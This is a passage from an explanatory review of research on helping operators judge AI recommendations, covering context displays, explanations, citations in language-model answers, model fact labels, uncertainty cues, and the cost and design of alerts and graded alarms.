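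Context made no significant difference to overall agreement with the unreliable computer, either before or after participants saw its recommendation. But it had a clear effect on landings where the computer was wrong. As participants learned more about the conditions, their acceptance of wrong recommendations fell towards 40% and their acceptance of correct ones rose towards 100%. These changes move overall agreement in opposite directions, which helps explain why the overall test found no significant difference.

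This is the strongest evidence in the series that context reduces over-reliance, although people with context still accepted about four in ten wrong recommendations. Ratings of trust in the computer's capabilities did not differ significantly between people with and without context (p = 0.48), so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect.

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the computer's errors to be detectable by novices. The errors may have been even easier to detect than that suggests, because the computer always judged the conditions correctly, even when its recommendation was wrong. If it labelled the conditions risky but recommended landing, participants who were shown context could notice the contradiction without assessing the weather themselves. A real system that misread a dust storm would probably get both the conditions and the recommendation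 wrong, so the two would look consistent.

It is also uncertain how well participants understood the computer's weakness. According to the abstract of the journal version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, they could pinpoint the limits of its capabilities. In the 2023 paper, the researchers inferred this from which recommendations people accepted, and none of the measures they list asked participants to name the conditions in which the computer failed. They also did not directly measure situation awareness in participants who never saw the conditions, so the link between awareness and better decisions is also an inference.

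A third study presented context at levels ranging from more abstract to more detailed. Srivastava and Feigh (2024) write in their summary of it, in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, that the level of detail did not affect performance, shared awareness or trust. They conclude that context helps even in "overwhelming levels of detail". That would give designers a lot of freedom, but the finding may not apply to jobs where operators have to read quickly.

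### Context compared with an explanation

The last study compared showing context with explaining each recommendation. It used data from 180 people, who all worked with the computer that was right 60% of the time. One group had only the charts, a second also had context, a third had the charts and an explanation, and a fourth had all three. The explanation was one sentence, shown with the recommendation, that cited two or three of the six charts as the reason for it.

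About 70% of final decisions were correct without help, compared with about 80% when people were given context, an explanation or both. Each of the three kinds of help was significantly better than none, but they did not differ significantly from one another.

The 80% figure is consistent with what happened in the second study. Someone who accepts 95% of the correct recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones would make the right decision in 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 60 = 81% of landings. This is well above the computer's own 60%, but in the first study, people with context were right in 80–95% of landings before they saw any recommendation. If the landings in the two studies were about equally hard, the unreliable computer added nothing to people's accuracy and may have reduced it. Being right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question is only slightly better than a coin toss, so the study mostly shows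 how to protect people from unreliable recommendations.

The one apparent advantage of context was that participants who had it changed their decisions to match the computer's slightly less often than those with only an explanation. Srivastava and Feigh interpret this as less reliance on the AI, and argue that context leaves people better able to contribute their own judgement.

The statistical support for this difference is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports an F-value of 3.469, with 3 and 172 degrees of freedom, and a p-value far below 0.0001. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and that value corresponds to a p of about 0.02, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the test covers all four groups at once, so it shows only that some of them differed, not that context led to less deference than explanation. More changes of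 mind also aren't necessarily worse, since some would have been from a wrong decision to a right one.

The groups also differed in more than the kind of help they received. The data for the group without help and the group with context came from the earlier studies, so the researchers did not randomly assign people between context and explanation. Any change in who signed up, or in how the researchers ran the sessions, could have contributed to the results. Timing could also have contributed, because participants saw the context before making their own decision but saw the explanation only afterwards, when the computer's recommendation was already on the screen. An explanation shown earlier, or context shown later, might have affected deference differently.

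On the other hand, the explanations may have been unusually helpful. When the computer was wrong, its explanation cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the recommendation, so a participant who checked them had a good chance of finding the mistake. But explanations of real models can make a wrong answer look reasonable, as the sensible-looking bar for marital status did in Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's income experiment.

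According to the abstract, people with context were also better at identifying when the computer erred. The results are less clear, since acceptance of wrong recommendations fell towards 40% with either context or an explanation. The study gives designers a reason to consider context where explanations are difficult or impossible to produce, but it doesn't establish that context works better.

### Surveillance aircraft and ships

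An earlier experiment on military planning also found that context helps when advice is unreliable. In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, Rovira, Cross and colleagues (2014) had 17 people rapidly reassign surveillance aircraft in a simulation. They compared planning by hand, with an automated aid, and with an aid that also displayed context. The aid was right 80% of the time, and they varied how demanding the task was. They measured surveillance coverage and how long participants took to replan the routes.

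When the aid was right, people achieved significantly better coverage than they did by hand. Performance suffered when it was wrong, but the context display partly offset the loss. The sample was small, but a system that is right 80% of the time is closer to one an organisation might use than the unreliable Mission Computer is.

Rovira and colleagues recommend showing "the state of factors that affect the reliability of the automation's recommendation". This rule is narrower than showing everything the AI uses, and probably more useful. In the Mars task, the weather predicted when the computer would fail, so the screen about dust storms was more useful for judging its advice than the other two screens. A designer who follows this rule must first find out which conditions make the system unreliable, for instance by comparing its error rates in different conditions.

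Just telling operators which conditions the system considers may help them. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested this with a simplified task in which people had to prevent ship collisions. In the first of two experiments, they told some participants beforehand which features of the task the automated aid used. These participants followed the aid's advice more and performed better. In the second, showing confidence estimates next to the recommendations brought no benefit. The two cues weren't compared directly because they appeared in separate experiments, but a sentence in the instructions is much easier to add than a new display. The benefit came from people following the aid more, whereas context in the Mars task helped people reject wrong advice.

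### Time, effort and too much to read

Context gives operators more to do. In the Mars studies, participants who saw the task conditions reported more effort and mental demand, whether or not the computer was reliable. With the perfect computer, they also found the task less frustrating and felt they had performed better, but neither benefit was significant with the unreliable one. In the last study, participants found context slightly more demanding than an explanation, but equally frustrating.

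Showing context also slowed people down. Srivastava and Feigh report that people without context or an explanation took roughly three seconds per landing, which seems very short for reading six charts, and that every kind of help made them slower. Having to mark each chart as good, bad or maybe caused the largest delay. It is unclear whether marking the charts improved accuracy, because the paper's statistical table lists a significant effect (p = 0.014) while the text reports that only the kind of help mattered. In the first study, marking the charts had no significant effect on people's decisions and made the task less pleasant.

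The Mars task had no time limit, so it is a poor guide to what happens when there is more context than an operator can read. *On the Effect of Contextual Information on Human Delegation Behavior* (2024) describes the danger as cognitive overload, in which information arrives faster than a person can process it and they may misread or overlook the most important details. A physician with one patient can probably read twenty measurements, but a nurse monitoring a full emergency department can't read twenty for every patient. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* cites an earlier survey of five experiments in which showing people more about an automated system did not consistently improve their performance. One of the five measured pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, and found a possible increase in workload.

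However, *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that additional information led to faster decisions and lower workload in an experiment on choosing uncrewed vehicles for missions. The information significantly improved accuracy only when participants also received a recommendation. But recommendations made people worse at telling whether the system's information was accurate, and participants seemed to examine the information more closely without one. Designers therefore can't assume that operators will check the context just because it is on the screen.

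Spreading the reading over time can reduce the burden. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) studied 32 professional pilots handling diversions, in which a flight must land somewhere other than its destination. It compared recommendations with continuous support, which helps pilots build their view of the situation during the flight. Continuous support let pilots think beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when they also had recommendations. However, the support could be disrupted, and an approach that relies on following the situation throughout a flight may not suit someone who has to take over suddenly.

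Letting operators choose how much to see may not help. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when the system was more transparent, but those who could set the level themselves were no more accurate than those with a fixed level.

Even when operators have time to read the context, the AI's advice can distract them from it. The working paper *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports an experiment in which radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and the patient's clinical history. The AI had not used the history, so only the radiologists could take it into account. Without the AI, the history improved their assessments most in the cases where it was most valuable. When they saw both the history and the AI's prediction, this pattern reversed, and their assessments were furthest from the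 fully informed benchmark in the cases where the history should have helped most.

Some loss of attention to the history is rational. Suppose the X-ray and the history are equally precise evidence, so an ideal reader weights them equally. If the AI doubles the precision of what the reader learns from the X-ray, the history's weight should fall from a half to a third. But in the experiment, the history lost about 2.6 times as much of its value as this kind of reasoning would justify. The radiologists kept working, but they engaged less with the history, and their assessments stayed closer to the AI's prediction. The loss affected all but the most skilled groups.

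The order in which operators see information may therefore matter as much as the information itself. In the Mars task, participants assessed the conditions and made their own decision before the computer's recommendation appeared, so the recommendation couldn't distract them from the weather. Showing the same information beside a recommendation that is already on the screen may not produce the same results.

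## Showing where the data came from

A physician reassured by a normal lactate reading beside a low sepsis score also needs to know whether the blood sample is ten minutes or five hours old. A provenance cue gives this kind of information. It can describe the data for the current case, the model's training data, or how well the two match. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the cue describes | Example for a sepsis score | Does it vary by patient? |
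|---|---|---|
| The inputs to this output | "Lactate measured five hours ago" | Yes |
| The training data | "Trained on adult patients at one city hospital" | No |
| How far this case resembles the training data | "Very few similar patients in the training data" | Yes |

A description of the training data is the same for every patient, so it can't show a physician which scores to doubt unless someone compares it with each patient.

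### How old data leads to a wrong forecast

The National Academies describe levels of uncertainty that run from the data through the assessment and the forecast to the decision. They take these levels from a model by the human-factors researchers Endsley and Jones. Each level depends on the one before, so a stale reading can make the forecast wrong even if the algorithm is sound.

Suppose a sepsis model uses each patient's latest lactate reading but not the reading's age. In this invented example, 4% of patients whose lactate is normal now will develop sepsis, compared with 40% of those whose lactate is raised. One patient's last reading was normal, but it is five hours old, and in a quarter of such patients lactate has since risen.

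| Level | Effect of the old reading |
|---|---|
| Data | There is a 75% chance that the lactate is still normal |
| Assessment | The model treats the patient as stable, which is out of date for one such patient in four |
| Forecast | The risk is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 40% = 13%, instead of 4% |
| Decision | Waiting is harder to justify than it would be at 4% |

The model's confidence doesn't reveal which readings are old. If 80% of normal readings are fresh and 20% are five hours old, the average risk of sepsis is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 13% = 5.8%. The model therefore shows 94% confidence in "no sepsis" for all these patients. This confidence is well calibrated, because the model is right about 94% of the time overall, but it is right for 96% of patients with fresh readings and only 87% of those with old ones. A physician who sees that a reading is five hours old has good reason to trust the 94% less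 and can order a new test, which would change the estimated risk to either 4% or 40%.

Developers could instead train the model to take the age of each reading into account. Its confidence would then fall to 87% for this patient, but a physician couldn't tell from that figure alone that a new lactate test could remove much of the uncertainty. Showing the reading's age as well would solve this, but a physician who didn't know that the 87% already accounted for it might discount the prediction a second time.

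There is little controlled evidence on the effects of cues about a single case's inputs. In the income experiment described earlier, telling people that their model ignored marital status did not significantly change how much they relied on the model, but this told them about a gap that applied to every case rather than warning them about a particular one. Researchers have done much more work on the sources that language models cite.

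### Citations in language models' answers

When a language model searches the web, citations can show the reader which pages it used for its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how such sources affect people's decisions. The 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. For each question, they saw a response from a fictional AI that was right half the time. The response could include a written explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

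The first two columns of numbers give the share of questions that participants answered correctly. The last two give the overall accuracy those results imply with AIs that are right 50% and 90% of the time, assuming people would treat the AI's right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment.

| What came with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | Overall, 50% accurate AI | Overall, 90% accurate AI |
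|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations led people to accept more of the AI's answers, whether correct or wrong. Sources alone reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68%, while acceptance of correct ones rose from 67% to 73%. Kim and colleagues don't report that rise as statistically significant by itself, but the effect of sources differed significantly between correct and wrong answers (p = 0.002).

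Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on the AI's accuracy. The explanation raised participants' accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, adding the explanation would improve overall accuracy if the AI was right more than 8.7 / (8.7 + 6.5) ≈ 57% of the time.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 opened one in all four of the tasks that offered links. When the AI was wrong, participants answered 37% of questions correctly if they opened a source and 24% if they didn't, compared with 19.5% when there were no sources. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful people opened sources. Opening a source helps only if the reader then finds the relevant fact and believes it over the AI. Participants who opened one still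 gave the AI's wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were genuine, relevant and generally accurate.

Some errors are visible without a click because the explanation contradicts the answer. This happened for three of the 12 wrong answers. In one case, the answer was that skin contains more water than lungs, but the explanation listed skin as 64% water and lungs as 83%. Participants answered correctly 30% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 17% when it was consistent. The inconsistencies appeared on only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of this gap. Participants still accepted the contradicted answers about 70% of the time.

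### When citations don't support the answer

Kim and colleagues used good sources, but language models can also cite pages that are irrelevant or don't exist. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-generated search answers on public issues to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Reference links raised trust in the answers, with no detectable difference between valid links and broken or invented ones. Links also led people to click more and spend longer on the results, so they prompted some checking. The rise in trust was statistically significant for three of the nine topics, including inflation but not vaccines or gun control.

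Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant citations, while others saw random ones taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, but trusted answers with relevant citations more than those with random ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

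Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or about 10%. Checking meant holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address, which is much less work than reading the page. When people checked random citations, their trust averaged 7.55 out of 10, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations. The address alone may have shown them that a link was to an unrelated subject, although people who were already suspicious were probably more likely to check. It would be much harder to spot a page on the right subject that doesn't support the claim.

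In this experiment, the chatbot wrote each answer first, and the researchers then searched Google for pages that matched it. The relevant pages could corroborate an answer, but even they didn't show what the model had used to produce it. Readers can't tell from a number in brackets whether a page was the source of an answer or was found afterward.

Ordinary users also seem to pay more attention to whether an answer has citations than to whether those citations support it. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared answers by two anonymous AI systems with web search. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. For a sample of 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Users' votes were associated almost as strongly with irrelevant citations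 (0.273) as with supporting ones (0.285), where 0 would mean no association. These are correlations, so answers with more citations may also have been better in other ways.

Researchers seem to judge citations more critically. *SciArena* (2025) collected similar votes from scientists on answers to questions about the research literature, and found a clear preference for citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of those comparisons. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points when its number of citations, relative to the competing answer, increased by one standard deviation, and rose by 1.8 points with the same increase in the diversity of its sources. In a set of 169 comparisons, PhD-level judges also marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.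 Specialists may recognise a paper from its authors and year, which would let them judge a source without opening it.

None of these studies measured how often bad citations lead people to wrong decisions. Kim and colleagues measured decisions but used only good sources. Ding and colleagues, and Li and Aral, tested bad sources but measured trust rather than decisions. In practice, wrong answers and poor citations may well occur together, so the benefit Kim and colleagues found could shrink or disappear.

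### Describing the training data

A model can make bad predictions from good inputs if its training data was unsuitable. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) turned technical documentation for datasets into questions and answers for ordinary users. Users could read how researchers collected and labelled the data, which groups of people it covered, what it was suitable for, and what problems it had.

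In the main study, 27 people read about four imagined AI systems. The training data for bail decisions and facial expression recognition had obvious problems, such as small samples and an uneven mix of people. The data for university admissions and speech recognition was more balanced. On a scale from 6 to 42, median trust was 26.5 for the systems with problematic data and 31 for the others. Fairness ratings were also lower for the systems with problematic data, and both differences were statistically significant. Machine learning experts and beginners gave similar ratings, but each group had only eight to ten people, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

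The problems always appeared with the same two systems, so part of the gap may reflect how people feel about algorithms that recommend bail. All participants received the training-data information and none made decisions with the systems, so the study can't show whether the information improved anyone's reliance on an AI. Participants spent an average of 31 minutes reading about the four systems and completing the questionnaires, far more time than an operator would have during a case.

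In interviews, 22 participants said that the content of the descriptions affected their trust, but the other five said simply having a description made them trust the system more. Some content may also have affected trust for poor reasons. Human labelling is common in machine learning and isn't a fault in itself, but one participant lost confidence on learning that people recruited online had processed the data, not a clever algorithm as they had assumed.

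### Labels for clinical models

Hospitals have tried to condense this kind of information into a single page. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes the "Model Facts" label, which is similar to the information sheet that comes with a medicine. The label lists the model's name, version and location, briefly explains how the model calculates a score, and reports how well it performed and on which patients. It also includes directions for use and warnings. The example label for a sepsis model warns clinicians not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation.

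The idea arose after a team built a model to predict which patients would die in hospital, so that staff could discuss goals of care with them early. Someone asked whether the model could also help decide who should go to intensive care. Sendak and colleagues recalled an earlier model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as at low risk of death. Those patients had done well because hospitals sent them to intensive care, so using the model to decide who needed less treatment could have been deadly. A confidence figure wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the predictions could be accurate for patients who received the usual care.

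The first Model Facts label was for Sepsis Watch, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*. But the emergency physician learns of a Sepsis Watch alarm from a nurse's phone call, and may never see a label in the software. Sendak and colleagues leave open where the information should appear, and ask how it could reach someone who receives a text message without realising that a model was involved. They cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that publishing information isn't enough, because people must be able to find, understand and assess it.

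Sendak and colleagues wrote that their label needed rigorous testing before anyone adopted it. They point to earlier work they consider instructive, including the "Drug Facts" box for medicines, which researchers have evaluated in several randomised trials. No comparable trial appears to have tested whether clinicians consult a model label while treating patients, or whether it improves their decisions.

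American regulators nevertheless adopted the idea. From January 2025, vendors of electronic health records had to disclose 31 facts about the AI products they distributed, and DIHI updated its label to match. ONC, the federal office that certifies health-record software, then proposed removing these "model card" requirements in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) argued for keeping the requirements and likened the cards to nutrition labels. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* has since removed or revised a range of certification requirements, though the announcement doesn't mention model cards.

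The regulator's objection describes the evidence fairly, but an untested label could still be useful. The hospital committee that chooses a model has time to read about its training data, and could reject a model developed on patients very different from the hospital's own. That would protect physicians who never open the label, though it wouldn't help them recognise an unusual patient once the model was in use.

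### Recognising unfamiliar cases

The system could compare each new case with its training data, so operators wouldn't have to read about the data and make the comparison themselves. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) recommends this for military coalitions, where analysts may have to use a partner's AI without time to learn its weaknesses.

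Aleatoric uncertainty comes from unpredictability in the situation itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. A blurred image of a familiar vehicle may not contain enough detail to identify it, however many similar images the model has seen. If the vehicle is of a type missing from the training data, adding examples of that type could solve the problem. Without them, an ordinary classifier may still assign a high probability to one of the types it was trained on.

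One method for separating the two, evidential learning, has the network estimate how much evidence it has for each class. With two classes, the network produces two positive numbers. Their ratio gives the probability, and their total shows how much evidence lies behind it. If p is the probability of one class and S is the total, the standard deviation of the estimate is:

√(p(1 − p) / (S + 1))

Values of 4 and 1 give a probability of 80% with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, while values of 400 and 100 give the same probability with a standard deviation of about 2 points. A display that showed only "80%" would hide this difference. The method is useful only if the network produces low totals for unfamiliar cases, and Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that estimating uncertainty reliably remains technically difficult.

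The paper gives a hypothetical example of why an analyst might want both this cue and an explanation. A classifier has learned to identify enemy vehicles by their camouflage. If it misidentifies a vehicle with a familiar pattern, an explanation that highlights the camouflage could expose the mistake to an analyst who knows that the enemy uses the same patterns on different vehicles. If the enemy introduces a new pattern, the explanation may be meaningless, but high epistemic uncertainty would warn the analyst not to trust the classification. The paper doesn't test whether people would use this warning well.

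Simpler checks could work without a new kind of model. The sepsis label has warnings about patients who are in intensive care or have already had an episode of sepsis, and software can look up whether either applies. The software could then show the relevant warning beside the score, or withhold the score, so the physician wouldn't have to remember the label.

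## Alerts at decision points

A warning beside a score helps only if the physician is looking at the screen. A decision-point alert interrupts the operator, as the Duke nurse's phone call does. Interruptions take time and attention, so designers have to decide which cases justify interrupting the operator.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an AI system handles cases on its own but can call an operator to review any of them. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, q the share of errors that a review catches, and c the cost of the review. Let L be the extra cost of an error that nobody catches, compared with one that the operator catches in time. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With a review it is c + p(1 − q)L, because the operator spends the time and still misses some errors. The alert pays when the review lowers the expected loss, which simplifies to:

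p × q × L > c

Dividing both sides by qL gives the lowest chance of error that justifies an alert:

p* = c / (qL)

If an error wastes 100 minutes and a 5-minute review catches 80% of errors, a review saves more time than it takes when the chance of error is above 5 / (0.8 × 100) = 6.25%. At a 10% chance of error, the review saves 8 minutes on average and takes 5. At 3%, it saves only 2.4 minutes, so the system should continue without alerting the operator.

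A system with calibrated confidence could apply this rule by alerting the operator whenever its confidence fell below 93.75%. Its confidence must also discriminate well between correct and incorrect outputs. Suppose a system is wrong on 4% of 1,000 cases. Reviewing all 1,000 would take 5,000 minutes and save 3,200. But if the system can pick out 200 cases with a 12% chance of error, reviewing only those takes 1,000 minutes and saves 1,920. If the system showed 96% confidence on every case, the operator couldn't tell which 200 to review.

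The formula assumes that reviews never do harm. If the operator also changes 2% of correct outputs to wrong ones, the threshold in the example rises from 6.25% to about 8.5%.

The harm from a medical error is hard to measure in minutes, but a hospital can apply the rule if it decides how many times worse a missed case is than an unnecessary review. If it considers a missed case of sepsis 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary chart review, and reviews catch 80% of cases, it should alert someone when the risk is as low as 0.125%, even though nearly all alerts at that risk would be false.

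### Why most alerts are false when errors are rare

An accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms. The table shows 10,000 outputs from a system that is wrong 1% of the time. A detector flags 90% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output wrong** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Output correct** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, about 15%, are real. Most are false because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1, so flagging even a small share of them produces many false alerts.

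The share of alerts that are real therefore depends on where an organisation uses the detector. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) used one detector throughout their first experiment and varied only how common faults were. It caught 80% of faults and flagged 40% of sound items. 10% of its alarms were real when about 5% of items were faulty, and 90% were real when about 82% were faulty. A hospital that buys an alarm tested on very sick patients should expect a larger share of the alarms to be false on a general ward.

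Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but the system then misses more real events. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* describes a model that uses wearable sensors to detect people getting out of bed. The model separated these movements from others almost perfectly, but they made up only about 2% of the recordings. With a threshold of 20%, the model caught 94% of them and gave 4 false alarms an hour. At 70%, it caught 87% and gave 0.7 false alarms an hour. These figures come from public recordings rather than a working ward.

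The problem grows when one system monitors several things. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated alarms for nine symptoms that might worsen after treatment. With a 10% alarm rate for each symptom, at least one alarm preceded 36% of treatments. The researchers tried two ways to lower that total to 10%, either giving each symptom an equal share of the alarms or using a single risk threshold of 41% for all symptoms. The single threshold produced no alarms for nausea or anxiety, which rarely got worse. Using one threshold would make sense if every symptom were equally harmful to miss. Otherwise, under the cost rule, each symptom needs its own threshold.

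An alert that is usually false can still be worth answering. In the example where 15% of alerts are real, each careful 5-minute review saves on average about 0.154 × 0.8 × 100 = 12 minutes. The rule no longer holds if the false alarms lead operators to review less carefully, because q then falls and the threshold rises.

### How false alarms affect later responses

People who hear many false alarms often start to ignore the real ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues' first experiment shows how strong this effect can be. In a simulated chemical plant, 56 students did arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system flagged containers that might be faulty. They had five seconds to decide whether to rework each container and could not check whether an alarm was right. After they practised with feedback, the researchers told them the system's exact error rates.

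Participants eventually responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were real, and to nearly all when 70% or 90% were real. Among the 35 people whose alarms were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and the remaining three responded to almost every alarm.

Ignoring these alarms was often sensible. Participants gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether they missed a fault or reworked a sound container. If they had no other information and fewer than half the alarms were real, the best policy was to ignore every alarm rather than respond to a random share of them. For example, if 30% are real, ignoring them all gives the right decision 70% of the time, while responding to 30% of them at random gives 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. The experiment doesn't show that people would ignore an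 alarm so readily when a miss could kill someone.

In the later experiments, Manzey and colleagues let participants check alarms against other data, and the cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically. This happened even when checking took more effort, but it depended on how much other work participants had.

In air traffic control, conflict alerts warn controllers that two aircraft may get too close. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that in the centres that handle aircraft between airports, 62% of these alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. They based the estimates on how long real alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded.

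Yet air traffic controllers don't seem to have stopped responding to alerts. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar data around 497 conflict alerts, 47% of them false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. They were already watching the aircraft, so the alert was a second check on their own judgement, whereas the students in the chemical plant had only the alarm. Facilities can differ in many other ways, though, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than an experiment would.

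Operators may also be slow to notice when alerts improve. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Their beliefs about the AI's accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as fast as the evidence justified. They also carried these beliefs into the next task, although the AI's accuracy there was different. Someone who rated the AI ten points higher at the end of one task rated it about three or four points higher at the start of the next. The experiment didn't involve alerts, but the same habits would lead people to keep ignoring an alarm for some time after its designers had fixed it.

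### Graded alarms

A yes-or-no alarm gives the same signal for a 20% chance of a fault as for a 95% chance. A graded alarm gives different signals, for example an amber warning for a possible fault and a red alarm for a likely one. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared the two designs in a similar chemical-plant task. Both systems flagged the same number of containers, but the graded system divided them into alarms and warnings. The table shows the results when participants couldn't check the signals.

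| Signal | Share that were real | Share that participants acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no alarm | 43% | 70% |
| Graded system: alarm | 88% | 99% |
| Graded system: warning | 29% | 31% |

Participants with graded alarms made fewer wrong decisions, got more of their other work done and trusted the system more. They ignored more signals in total, but mostly the ones that were likely to be false.

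However, the gain came from avoiding unnecessary work rather than catching more faults. Each block had 68 signals, of which 29 were real. Participants could not tell real from false signals of the same colour, so their response rates give a rough estimate of their errors. With yes-or-no alarms, they would have made about 27 unnecessary repairs and missed 9 of the flagged faults. Graded alarms would have cut the unnecessary repairs to about 13 but raised the misses to 10 or 11, because 15 of the real faults had only a warning.

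A follow-up with 44 students, *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, found the same pattern. It compared a yes-or-no alarm system with graded systems that had three or four levels, counting the green light. Participants made the fewest wrong decisions with four levels and the most with yes-or-no alarms. The number of missed faults did not differ significantly between systems.

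The four-level system may have worked because its users largely reduced it to two levels, rather than because of its extra detail. They responded to all 16 red alarms and 12 of the 18 amber warnings, but to only 1 of the 34 yellow ones, so they largely treated yellow as green. Wiczorek and colleagues pointed out that a yes-or-no alarm with a stricter threshold might therefore do just as well.

A later experiment supports that suspicion. *Do we really need more stages?* compared graded systems with yes-or-no alarms set to a lenient or a strict threshold. The four-level system and the strict yes-or-no alarm both helped people tell real problems from false ones better than the lenient alarm did. People using the strict alarm also missed the fewest problems, even though the alarm itself missed more of them, which can happen when people take a system's alarms seriously.

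Extra levels make most sense when each one calls for a different action. In the opening example, suppose the operator could also redo the work immediately instead of reviewing it, which fixes any error but wastes 20 minutes if the output was right. The expected costs in minutes are:

- leave it alone: 100p
- review it: 5 + 20p
- redo it: 20(1 − p)

It is cheapest to leave the output alone when the chance of error is below 6.25%, to review it between 6.25% and 37.5%, and to redo it above 37.5%. A designer could mark these ranges green, amber and red, and a fourth colour would give operators more to read without changing what they should do.

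### Asking people to judge first

An alert can draw an operator's attention to a case without making them think it through. If the AI's answer is already on the screen, the quickest response is to accept it. The alert can instead prompt the operator for their own judgement before showing the advice.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested prompts of this kind, which they call cognitive forcing functions and which interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's advice. One design asked people to decide before they saw the recommendation, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

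Operators who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer also create information that the AI lacks. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's income experiment, people were right 65% of the time on average and the AI 75%. If their errors were independent, the AI would be wrong in 15% of the cases where the two agree and 38% of those where they disagree. Disagreement can therefore work as an alert even if the AI's confidence is uninformative. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, the 38% would fall to 31%, because the person and the AI would share more of their mistakes.

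However, someone has to judge every case, including the easy ones, so the review cost c applies to all of them. A system could save time by asking for a first judgement only when the chance of error is above the alert threshold, but it would then miss disagreements on cases where the AI is confidently wrong.

Answering first protects people from bad advice, but it doesn't ensure that they weigh good advice correctly, and writing down an answer may make them reluctant to change it. In the income experiment, participants always answered alone first, and their final answers were still less accurate than the AI's.

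### Leaving confident cases to the AI

If people give too little weight to good advice from an AI, an organisation could automate the cases where the AI is usually right. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) develops a method for deciding which cases to automate and tests it on fact-checking.

Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access, supplied a calibrated probability x that each statement was true. If the AI decides alone, it picks the more likely answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The researchers needed to know V(x), the probability that a person who sees x gets the answer right. The design that makes the most correct decisions follows a simple rule:

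automate the case if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise give it to a person

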